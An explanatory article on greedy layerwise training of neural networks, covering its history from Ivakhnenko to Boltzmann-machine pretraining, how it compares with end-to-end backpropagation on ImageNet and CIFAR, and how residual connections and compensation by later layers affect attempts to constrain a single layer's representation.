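# Greedy layerwise training and what it teaches about constraining network internals

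## What does it mean to train a network layer by layer?

Greedy layerwise training trains a neural network one layer at a time. Each layer learns from its own objective and is then frozen before the next layer starts learning. The dominant method today is end-to-end training, which adjusts all the layers together using the error at the network's final output. Some methods fall between the two, such as those that freeze layers one after another during training and those that start with a shallow network and add layers to it. Engineers have mostly used these alternatives to save computation or memory, but they are also relevant to AI safety. Researchers who want a network to be interpretable or safe sometimes impose a property on one of its layers, for instance by making a unit represent a named concept. Whether this works depends on what the rest of the network learns around the constrained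 layer.

### A small network and its errors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations, and its activations for a given input are its representation of that input.

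Suppose a network has two inputs, 1 and 2, two hidden units, A and B, and one output. Unit A has weights 1 and 0.5, so its activation is 1×1 + 0.5×2 = 2. Unit B has weights −1 and 1, so its activation is −1×1 + 1×2 = 1. The output layer multiplies A's activation by 2 and B's by −1 and adds the results, which gives 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. If the correct answer is 5, the output is too low by 2. A loss function turns this error into a single number for training to reduce. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is 2.

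Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradients of the output weights are easy to compute because those weights act on the output directly, while the first-layer weights act on it only through A and B. Backpropagation finds their gradients with the chain rule, starting from the output and working back one layer at a time. The error (output minus target) is −2. Multiplying it by the output weights gives gradients of −4 for A and +2 for B, so raising A would lower the loss and raising B would increase it. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the gradients of the first-layer weights. One step of size 0.01 on all six weights moves the output from 3 to about 3.6 and cuts the loss from 2 to about 0.97.

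If we swap the output weights, so that A has −1 and B has 2, and leave everything else as it was at the start, the output becomes 0 and the error −5. The values passed back are +5 for A and −10 for B, so A should now fall and B should rise. This reversal comes entirely from the layer above, since the data and the first layer are unchanged. Guerguiev et al. (2017), writing about how the brain might learn, make the general point that the credit due to an early connection depends on the connections downstream of it. Working out that credit is the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it by using the later weights explicitly.

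Nobody has to specify what A and B should stand for. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that popularised the method, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams stressed that hidden units come to represent important features of the task by themselves. However, this means that the role of each layer is specified only indirectly, which is one reason researchers have tried other methods.

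### One minimisation or several

Call the layers of a slightly deeper network f₁, f₂ and f₃, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. For an input x with target t and a loss ℓ, end-to-end training is a single minimisation:

Choose θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ together to minimise the average of ℓ( f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), t ).

Greedy layerwise training instead trains the layers one after another. The first layer does not predict the target itself, so the trainer attaches an auxiliary head, a small temporary network c₁ that predicts the target from the layer's activations. The loss on that prediction is called a local loss.

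1. Choose θ₁ and the weights of c₁ to minimise the average of ℓ( c₁(f₁(x)), t ). Fix θ₁ and discard c₁.
2. Compute h₁ = f₁(x) for every training example. Choose θ₂ and the weights of a new head c₂ to minimise the average of ℓ( c₂(f₂(h₁)), t ). Fix θ₂ and discard c₂.
3. Compute h₂ = f₂(h₁). Choose θ₃ to minimise the average of ℓ( f₃(h₂), t ).

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) uses essentially this algorithm to train image classifiers. The heads range from a linear classifier to small networks with one or two hidden layers.

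Every network that layer-by-layer training can produce is also a candidate in the joint minimisation, so a perfect joint minimisation could never end with a higher training loss. But gradient descent is not perfect, and a low training loss does not guarantee good results on new data. Belilovsky and colleagues prove that adding a layer need not make the training loss worse, provided the layer does no downsampling, because training can start with the new layer copying its input unchanged and the previous head reused. They also show that if each step misses its optimum by a small amount ε, then under certain conditions the final representation after J layers is off by an amount of order J²ε. This error is measured from the ideal greedy solution, and the bound does not show how far that solution is from what joint training would reach.

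According to *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026), the drawback of the greedy approach is that it updates earlier layers without any information about the output layers. In the small network, the direction in which A and B should move depended on the output weights. Under greedy training, it depends instead on the weights of a head that the trainer will soon discard.

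*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model into two or four blocks of consecutive layers and trains all the blocks simultaneously, rather than one after another. Every block but the last has an auxiliary head that predicts upcoming text. A stop-gradient operation at each boundary passes activations forward unchanged but blocks the error signal on the way back. The second block, for example, computes h₂ = f₂(stop[h₁]). This is called gradient isolation. Training minimises the sum of the local losses, but each block receives a gradient only from its own loss. With a single block there is no boundary, and the procedure is exactly end-to-end training. Moon and colleagues note that isolation removes backward feature correction, the improvement in lower-layer features that comes from training higher layers at the same time.

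Gradient isolation differs from freezing. An isolated block keeps learning, but nothing above it affects what it learns. A frozen layer's weights no longer update, but an error signal can still pass back through it to trainable layers below.

### Four procedures

The table below compares four procedures. Geoffrey Hinton's group trained stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (simple models that learn without labels) one layer at a time. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues then studied greedy pretraining in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006). At the time, they observed, gradient descent from random starting weights often got stuck in poor solutions. Greedy pretraining was used to find better starting weights for end-to-end training. Belilovsky and colleagues, by contrast, never train the whole network together.

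Progressive freezing instead trains all the layers at first, then stops updating them one by one, starting with the lowest. The usual motive, given in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), is that the lower layers of an image network learn textures, corners and edges quickly and often need no further updates. *FreezeOut* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) lowers the first layer's learning rate (the size of its steps) to zero partway through training, then does the same to each later layer in turn. It leaves each layer out of the backward pass once that layer's rate reaches zero.

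Stagewise growth adds depth during training. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) start with a four-layer image network and insert four copied layers at a time until the network has 24 or 32 layers. The copies have their own weights, and the old and new layers then train together. *InfiX-V1* (2026) applies a version of this to language models, placing a trimmed copy of the model on top of the original.

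| Procedure | What trains, and when | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pretraining | One layer at a time on a local objective, then all layers together on the final loss | Earlier layers, during the first phase only |
| Greedy training as the whole method | One layer or block at a time, each on its local loss | Each layer or block, permanently, once its turn is over |
| Progressive freezing | All layers together on the final loss, then fewer and fewer of them | Layers from the input upwards, each from its own freezing time |
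| Stagewise growth | A shallow network on the final loss, then a deeper one, old and new layers together | Nothing |

The boundaries are not strict. Some growth methods, as *Growing Transformers* (2025) points out, also freeze the older layers for part of the schedule.

### Fixed weights and constrained activations

Freezing a layer fixes its weights, but not necessarily its activations. If a trainer freezes only the fifth layer, its activations for a given input can still change, because the layers below it keep learning and pass it different values. Freezing all of the first five layers also fixes the fifth layer's representation of any given input.

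Proposals for interpretable or safe networks more often restrict activations, usually by adding a term to the loss that grows when the activations lack some property. A sparsity penalty pushes most activations towards zero. A concept penalty measures the mismatch between a unit's activation and a human label, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a red wing. The weights can still change, and many settings of them will satisfy the requirement. For example, if A in the small network must exceed 1 whenever the label is "yes", B can still take any value, and A could be 1.2 or 2. An output layer can use both B and the exact value of A.

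For some properties, restricting each layer also restricts the whole network. Belilovsky and colleagues give the example of a layer that never increases the distance between two inputs (a 1-Lipschitz layer). If every layer in a chain has this property, so does the chain. There is no such theorem for a label on a unit, because how higher layers use the unit depends on how they train.

Greedy training restricts each layer in two steps. It first trains the layer on a local loss, which is low when a simple head can predict the target from the layer's activations. It then freezes the layer's weights.

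Researchers find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. An auxiliary head can have exactly the same form as a probe, but unlike a probe's errors, its errors also change the layer beneath it.

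Alain and Bengio used linear probes to predict an image's category from the activations at different layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained end to end. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured, although the training loss applied directly only to the final layer. In this respect, ordinary training already produces something like the result that a greedy local loss is meant to produce. The deeper layers held information about the image in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. They could not have held more of it, since each layer computes its activations from those below.

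Probe results need careful reading, because even an untrained network can lower a probe's error. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the layers alone reduced it from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a more basic limit, which is that a probe can show that a property is present in a representation, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment he co-authored in which the models' training examples all had the same value of the property, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it.

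### Paths around a layer

In a plain chain of layers, whatever an early layer discards is lost to every layer above. Most modern networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives F(x) + x instead of F(x) alone. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this form because plain networks got worse as they got deeper. On the ImageNet photograph collection, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.0%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one.

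He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what follows when nothing but addition happens along the skip path. The input to the fourth layer is then a sum:

x₄ = x₁ + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + F₃(x₃)

The original x₁ remains as a separate term. The error signal also reaches x₁ directly, because the gradient at x₁ is the gradient at x₄ plus a part that has passed through the layers between them.

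Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what was there.

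In a residual network, restricting one layer's output restricts only part of what the next layer receives. Suppose a designer forces the output of the fifth layer, F₅(x₅), to be sparse or to match a set of labels. The sixth layer receives x₅ + F₅(x₅), and the restriction does not apply to x₅, the fifth layer's input. To control everything that the higher layers receive, the designer would have to restrict the whole sum or freeze every layer up to that depth.

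The effect of any such restriction depends on how the later layers respond to it. They may build on the restricted representation as the designer intended, or they may use another part of the stream or whatever detail the restriction leaves free. If they are still training, their weights can also shift until the restriction makes little difference to the output. Any change in later layers that offsets a restriction in this way is called compensation, and experiments are needed to determine how much of it occurs.

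## Why did deep learning begin with layer-by-layer pretraining, and why did it stop?

Layer-by-layer training is older than backpropagation. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method in 1965 that built networks several layers deep, fixing each layer before starting the next. Researchers returned to related ideas around 1990 and again in 2006, both times because they struggled to train deep networks end to end. The 2006 version, greedy pretraining, set off the modern growth of deep learning, but within about six years the leading image networks no longer used it.

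### Networks built piece by piece

Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, described the early method for English-speaking engineers. Each unit takes two inputs and computes a quadratic polynomial of them:

y = a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xⱼ + a₃xᵢxⱼ + a₄xᵢ² + a₅xⱼ²

The trainer chooses the six coefficients that bring y closest to the final target on the training data, which takes a single matrix calculation. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so the first layer can have 45 units. The trainer then measures each unit's error on separate test data, keeps the best units and feeds their outputs to the next layer. Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, where growers sow seeds from the best plants of each generation. Adding too many layers raised the error on the test data, much as breeding for too many generations spoils the stock.

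Backpropagation could train all the layers at once, but by the late 1980s it seemed to work only for shallow networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), credits Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis with identifying a major reason. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights and by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. Most networks then used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers therefore shrink the signal by a factor of about a million or more, unless large weights make up for it. Large enough weights can instead make the signal grow out of control.

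*The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) describes a second difficulty, which it calls the moving target problem. All the hidden units change at once, so the error signal reaching each unit keeps changing while that unit is learning a useful role. Suppose a task has two parts, A and B, and A causes the larger error. All the hidden units may adjust to reduce the error on A. Once they have solved A, they may all adjust to B, and the errors on A come back.

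Their solution was to train one hidden unit at a time. The network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. When training these connections no longer helps, the algorithm creates a candidate unit and adjusts its incoming weights to maximise

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

Here Vₚ is the candidate's activation on training example p, Eₚₒ is the remaining error at output o, and the bars mark averages over the examples. When S is high, the candidate's activation rises and falls with the remaining error, so the output layer can use it to cancel some of that error. The algorithm then freezes the unit's incoming weights, retrains all the output weights and begins the next unit.

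Fahlman and Lebiere tested this on 194 points arranged in two interlocking spirals, where the network had to tell which spiral each point belonged to. All 100 runs succeeded, taking an average of 1,700 passes through the data and using about 15 hidden units. The best earlier result with standard backpropagation took 20,000 passes on a network of similar size.

These units stayed frozen permanently. However, each new unit received the original inputs as well as the activations of all earlier hidden units, so a poor early unit could not cut later ones off from the data. The task also had only two inputs, so success on it is little evidence that a stack of frozen layers could handle images.

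### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The method that revived deep networks came from Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. Its building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Each unit is on (1) or off (0), and each combination of states has an energy:

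E(v, h) = − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

The wᵢⱼ are the connection weights, and the biases b and c make individual units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a combination is proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so combinations with lower energy are more likely.

In a machine with two visible units, one hidden unit, weights of 2 and −1, and no biases, if only the first visible unit is on, the energy is −2 with the hidden unit on and 0 with it off. The hidden unit is then on with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If only the second visible unit is on, the probability drops to about 0.27. The hidden unit is therefore a noisy detector for the first pattern. The same weights also map hidden states to likely visible ones, so the machine can generate data.

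Training aims to make the training images probable. The ideal change to each weight is proportional to a difference between two averages:

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with the data on the visible units − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ when the machine runs freely

The first average is easy to estimate. The second requires updating the two layers in turn until their states settle into the machine's own distribution, which can take very long. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had introduced in 2002, stops after a few updates. In its shortest form it works like this:

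1. Put a training image on the visible units and sample the hidden units.
2. Sample the visible units from those hidden states, which gives a reconstruction of the image.
3. Sample the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight in proportion to vᵢhⱼ from step 1 minus vᵢhⱼ from step 3.

This makes the training images more probable relative to the machine's own reconstructions. This rule only approximates the ideal one, but it is fast and needs neither labels nor an error signal from higher layers.

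### Stacking the machines

To build a deep network, Hinton and colleagues trained one machine on the images, froze its weights, and trained a second machine on its hidden activations. They repeated this to add more layers, and gave a mathematical reason to expect that another layer would help.

Let Q(h|v) be the probability that the frozen first layer gives to hidden states h when the image is v. For any choice of Q, the log probability of the image under the whole model has a lower bound:

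log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h|v) [ log p(h) + log p(v|h) ] − Σₕ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

With a single machine, Q is exactly right, so the bound equals log p(v). Freezing the first layer fixes both Q(h|v) and p(v|h), so only p(h), the probability that the rest of the model gives to the hidden states, can still change. Training a second machine on those hidden states raises the average of log p(h), which raises the bound. Since log p(v) can't be below the bound, it can't end up lower than it began.

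The guarantee holds only if the new machine starts out as good a model of the hidden states as the old one, which is simplest to arrange when all layers have the same size and the new layer can copy existing weights. Each machine must also learn by the exact rule, because the guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence. After the second layer, the bound generally no longer equals log p(v), so further layers are guaranteed not to lower the bound but could lower log p(v) itself. The bound also measures how well the model fits the images, not how well it classifies them.

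The network in the experiments did not meet these conditions. It had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and it learned by contrastive divergence. The theory made stacking plausible, but the evidence that it worked came from the experiments.

Those results came from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained each layer for 30 passes through 44,000 of the training images, adding the digit labels as extra inputs to the top machine. After this greedy stage, the network misclassified 2.49% of the test digits.

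They then trained all the layers together. An upward pass chose states for the hidden units from an image and adjusted the weights that generate each layer from the one above. A downward pass started from the top and adjusted the weights that infer each layer from the one below. This let the higher layers influence the lower ones for the first time. After 300 passes through the same 44,000 images, the error was 1.39%, about 44% lower than before joint training. Continuing with all 60,000 images lowered it to 1.25%. The best general-purpose networks trained by backpropagation had reached about 1.5%, and a support vector machine, a leading rival method, had reached 1.4%.

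Hinton and colleagues explained why the joint phase was needed. Training a single machine is equivalent to training the bottom of an infinitely deep network in which every layer has the same weights. Training therefore fits the first layer as if the layers above shared its weights. Once those layers have learned different weights, the first layer's weights are no longer the best ones.

### Autoencoders and labels

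Bengio and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the Boltzmann machines in greedy pretraining with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. An encoder turns the input into hidden activations, and a decoder reconstructs the input approximately from them. The trainer keeps the encoder, discards the decoder and trains another autoencoder on the encoder's activations. With an output layer on top, the stacked encoders become an ordinary classifier that backpropagation can train as a whole. Dana Ballard had proposed stacking autoencoders in 1987, but according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, his test task did not really need a deep network, so the benefit was hard to see.

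Bengio and colleagues also tried pretraining with labels. They ran the greedy algorithm from the previous section, with a small classifier for each layer, and then trained all the layers jointly. On MNIST, deep networks had a test error of 2.4% without pretraining, 2.0% with supervised pretraining, 1.4% with autoencoders and 1.2% with stacked Boltzmann machines. An ordinary network with a single hidden layer reached 1.9%, so the extra layers didn't help when pretraining was supervised.

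Bengio and colleagues suggested that the supervised method was too greedy. When a layer is trained to improve a small classifier's predictions, the training objective doesn't favor keeping information that the classifier cannot use, even if several more layers could have used it. An autoencoder has to keep enough information to rebuild its input, so more of it survives. Joint training followed in both cases but did not remove the difference.

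### Easier optimisation or better generalisation?

It was unclear why pretraining helped. It may have made optimisation easier by starting gradient descent at a point from which it could reach a lower training loss. Bengio and colleagues found some support for this. When they limited the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that it could not memorise the training set, pretrained networks had lower training error as well as test error.

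The other possibility was that pretraining acted as a regulariser, which restricts the solutions training can reach and so improves results on new data, often while raising training error. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained networks with one to five hidden layers, using up to 400 random starting points for each design on MNIST. They pretrained with Boltzmann machines or with denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild images that have had random parts erased.

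Without pretraining, test error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, and networks with five did not train successfully. With pretraining, test error fell steadily up to four layers and varied much less between starting points.

One simple explanation was that pretraining just produced weights of a better size. To check this, Erhan and colleagues recorded the distribution of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights from it. This kept the sizes but destroyed the patterns. The average test errors on MNIST were:

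| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the usual range | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, from the distribution of pretrained weights | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The patterns clearly mattered. Most of the other MNIST results supported the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser. Among networks with the same training loss, the pretrained ones had a lower test loss. Pretraining helped networks with large layers but harmed those with small ones, as one would expect if it restricted small networks that already had little freedom. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the 20-unit experiment without early stopping (ending training when results on held-out data stop improving), the pretrained networks finished with a higher training error and a lower test error. The earlier experiment had found the opposite for training error.

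Results from a much larger data set complicated the answer. A regulariser normally matters less as data accumulates, because the data rules out bad solutions. Erhan and colleagues therefore trained networks on ten million examples from a practically endless supply of distorted digits. The advantage of pretraining did not shrink, and the pretrained network they checked also did better on the training examples themselves, which looks like an optimisation effect.

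To reconcile these findings, they proposed that pretraining determines early on which region of possible weights a network will end up in. As weights grow, it becomes harder for gradient descent to leave its current region, so early training has a lasting influence. On this account, pretraining leads the network to a region that suits the structure of the images, which helps as long as that structure is also useful for predicting labels. They also replaced one million of the ten million training examples at a time and measured how much the final network changed. Examples from early in training had more influence than those from the middle. The account fits most of their results, although those results came from small images of digits and simple shapes and from networks that were already hard to train.

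### What replaced it

Pretraining had made up for problems that researchers soon found simpler ways to fix, including poorly scaled starting weights. Erhan and colleagues drew their random weights from the usual range of −1/√k to 1/√k, where k is the number of connections entering a unit. Weights in this range have a variance of 1/(3k), so a weighted sum of k inputs has only about a third of the inputs' variance, and after five layers the signal's variance can fall to 1/243 of its original value. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio pointed out this shrinkage in 2010 and proposed a wider range, chosen to keep activations and error signals at a similar size from layer to layer. The experiment with redrawn weights had tested only the weight sizes that pretraining produced, so it had not ruled out a gain from better sizes.

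The ReLU function dealt with the sigmoid's small slope. Its slope is exactly 1 whenever a unit is active, so an error signal can pass through many active units without being shrunk by their slopes. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that, with large labelled data sets, ReLU networks could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining. Pretraining could still help when most of the data had no labels.

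The best-known demonstration came a year later, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained an eight-layer ReLU network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, using graphics processors and starting from random weights. They also used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from their system's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They left out pretraining to keep the experiments simple, but wrote that they expected it to help.

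A lecture slide of Hinton's, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, reports a 2006 experiment by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. They used 600,000 extra distorted digits to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Layer-by-layer pretraining reduced the error on the 10,000 MNIST test images from 0.49% to 0.39%, a difference of ten images. A gain this small was easy to give up once a network could be trained well in one phase.

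*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* notes that by 2014, most of the neural networks that had won competitions used no unsupervised learning. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's inputs during training to keep their average and spread steady. This made it possible to train much deeper networks, including the residual networks of He and colleagues. These changes arrived close together and often in the same systems, so we can't tell from the history how much each one contributed to the end of pretraining.

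Developers of language models still use the word "pretraining", but they now mean a first phase in which the model learns to predict text, usually with all its layers training together.

### The layers did not stay frozen

In greedy pretraining, each layer was frozen only while the layers above it were first trained, and the successful recipe ended by unfreezing all of them. Its success is sometimes taken as proof that a deep network can be built one finished layer at a time, but it is not evidence that greedily learned layers can stay fixed without hurting performance.

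Some evidence suggests that the lowest layer needed little correction. When Erhan and colleagues visualized the first layer's weights before and after 7.5 million supervised updates, the two sets looked almost the same, while the third layer had changed more. But they compared the weights by eye, and many small changes to a layer's weights can add up to a large change in its activations. They also did not test keeping the first layer frozen during supervised training.

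Other evidence suggests that greedy training alone does reduce accuracy. In the digit network, joint training removed nearly half of the errors that the greedy stage had left. Erhan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the output layer received only the top hidden layer's activations. In those experiments, supervised training of the whole stack significantly improved classification on several data sets. They suspected that each layer had lost some information about the label, and that training the layers together helped recover it.

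Hinton and colleagues considered leaving out the joint phase, which took most of the week needed to train their network. They thought it might be better to use that time for larger and deeper greedy networks, or for combining several of them. They did not try this in that paper, and later work mostly kept the joint phase and eventually dropped the greedy one.

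## How close does greedy training come to end-to-end training?

Later experiments dropped the final phase of greedy pretraining, in which all the layers were trained together. On image classifiers of modest depth, greedy training has come within a few percentage points of end-to-end training, and has sometimes matched or beaten it. On language models it has so far done worse, and the gap grows with the number of separately trained blocks.

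### ImageNet without a joint phase

Alternatives to backpropagation often work on small data sets but fail on ImageNet, where the standard task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Belilovsky and colleagues cite feedback alignment, which sends the error signal back through random weights. It reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, compared with 68% for backpropagation, but only 6.6% on ImageNet, compared with 50.9%.

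Belilovsky and colleagues ran their greedy algorithm with auxiliary heads of different depths. Each step trains k hidden layers, including the new layer and any in the head. With k = 1, the head is only a linear classifier. With k = 2 it also has one convolutional layer, and with k = 3 it has two. Every head averages the activations over each quarter of the image before classifying, because a linear classifier on the full grid of activations would be very large in the early layers.

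They trained eight layers this way, then applied the k = 3 method to VGG-11, a standard image network. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which a network's first guess is correct.

| Network | Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, k = 1 | Greedy | 58.1% |
| Eight layers, k = 2 | Greedy | 65.7% |
| Eight layers, k = 3 | Greedy | 69.7% |
| VGG-11, k = 3 | Greedy | 67.6% |
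| VGG-11 | End to end | 67.9% |
| AlexNet | End to end | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | End to end | 72.9% |
| ResNet-152 | End to end | 78.3% |

VGG-11 is the fairest comparison because both versions have the same architecture and training schedule, and greedy training lost only 0.3 points. The 69.7% network is harder to compare with end-to-end training because the ImageNet results include no end-to-end version of it. That network is eleven layers deep, counting its last head, which stays in the finished model.

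With k = 1, each new layer built on the ones below. The correct label was among the five best guesses for about 23% of images after the first layer and for nearly 80% after the eighth. On CIFAR-10, Belilovsky and colleagues compared heads of different depths by training linear classifiers on every layer. With k = 1, the accuracy of these classifiers rose fastest in the early layers and then levelled off. With deeper heads (k = 2 or 3), it started lower and ended higher, although the local loss no longer directly favoured linear separation. Making each layer as useful as possible straight away was therefore not the best way to prepare for the layers above.

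A deeper head also makes the method less local. At k = 3, the error signal passes through two extra layers before it reaches the layer that will be kept. Those two layers only stand in for the ones that will later sit above the kept layer, but they let it learn features that need more processing before they help with the task.

The baselines were already old in 2019. AlexNet dates from 2012, the VGG networks from 2014 and ResNet-152 from 2015. The best single greedy network was 8.6 points behind ResNet-152, and image classifiers have improved a great deal since. Belilovsky and colleagues expected greedy training to extend to skip connections and very deep networks, but did not test this. Their experiment shows that greedy training can nearly match end-to-end training on a plain network with eight convolutional layers, a design that engineers had already replaced.

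### Training all the blocks at once

Training one layer at a time is slow, because the later layers cannot start until the earlier ones have finished. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, kept the same local losses but trained all the blocks simultaneously. For each batch of images, a block does three things:

1. It computes its activations and passes them to the next block.
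2. It computes its local loss through its own auxiliary head.
3. It updates its weights and starts on the next batch.

Under backpropagation, a block must wait for the batch to reach the top of the network and the error signal to return before it can update. Greedy training sends no error signal back between blocks, so different processors can train different blocks in parallel. But each block's inputs keep changing while the blocks below it learn. In theory, training still converges if the lower blocks' outputs settle quickly enough. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, simultaneous training soon caught up with one-at-a-time training and sometimes did slightly better on new images.

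On ImageNet, accuracy depended on the number of blocks. VGG-13 reached 66.6% end to end, 67.8% with four blocks, and 64.4% with each of its ten convolutional layers trained separately. ResNet-152 reached 74.4% end to end and 74.5% with two blocks. However, these end-to-end figures come from a shortened training schedule, and the published ResNet-152 in the earlier table reached 78.3%. The two-block ResNet-152 was also trained briefly, so longer training might have produced a larger difference between the two methods.

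Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, tried to improve the local loss itself. They gave each hidden layer two small heads. One predicts the label, as before. The other has a loss that covers every pair of images i and j in a batch:

L = Σᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

Here sᵢⱼ is the correlation between the head's outputs for the two images, and yᵢⱼ is the correlation between their labels, which is 1 if the images belong to the same category and close to 0 otherwise. Reducing this loss pulls the outputs for images of the same category together and pushes the others apart. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network had a test error of 5.99% when trained end to end. When trained greedily, its error was 8.40% with the prediction loss alone, 7.16% with the similarity loss alone and 5.58% with both.

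Nøkland and Eidnes chose their architectures and settings to suit the combined loss, and ran each experiment once. End-to-end training generally matched or beat the local losses on training error, so the local losses' advantage came from better generalisation. That advantage should shrink on large data sets, where overfitting is less of a problem, but they lacked the computing time to test on ImageNet. Their residual networks also did better without skip connections, which is a poor sign for a method meant to train modern architectures.

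*Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax, which trains without labels. It cuts each image into overlapping patches, and each block learns to use its representation of one patch to distinguish a patch lower down in the same image from randomly chosen patches. To do this, the representation must keep information that the two patches share, such as which object they belong to.

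Löwe and colleagues tested greedy training without labels on STL-10, an image set with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A linear classifier trained on the final representation from three isolated blocks reached 81.9% accuracy. Training end to end with the same kind of loss gave 80.5%, but its runs varied by about three points, so this is a tie. Training the three blocks one after another gave 79.8%. When Löwe and colleagues used labels instead, greedy training lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 65.2%. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues found in 2006 that pretraining with labels helped less than pretraining with autoencoders. The results were different for speech. In recognising the individual sounds of words, greedy training lowered accuracy by 2.4 points without labels and 4.3 points with them, and the networks trained with labels were more accurate overall.

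*Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* (Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) also trained blocks independently and without labels. According to Mansur and Zylberberg, this performed only slightly worse than backpropagation.

More recent work on image networks still finds a gap, and the gap is larger in deeper networks. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Lyu, Wu and Du, 2025) adds a penalty to each local loss to encourage the layer to drop details unrelated to the label. On CIFAR-100, this method was 1.0 point behind end-to-end training on VGG-11, with eight separately trained blocks, and 3.2 points behind on VGG-16, with thirteen. On ResNet-18 it was 3.6 points behind, while greedy training without the penalty was 5.9 points behind. This improvement is in tension with the usual view that greedily trained layers discard too much information.

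On two traffic-sign datasets, the greedy networks scored half a point higher, but every method scored above 97%. Lyu and colleagues also reran the method of Nøkland and Eidnes on a five-layer network, where it scored about a point below end-to-end training. They gave the similarity loss a weight of 0.01, whereas the main original experiments used 0.99, so this was not a close replication.

### Wider layers

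These experiments mostly took network width as given. Mansur and Zylberberg suspected that greedy training suits wide networks better than narrow ones. A narrow layer has little room for information beyond what helps reduce its own loss, whereas a wide one may also carry information that later layers can use.

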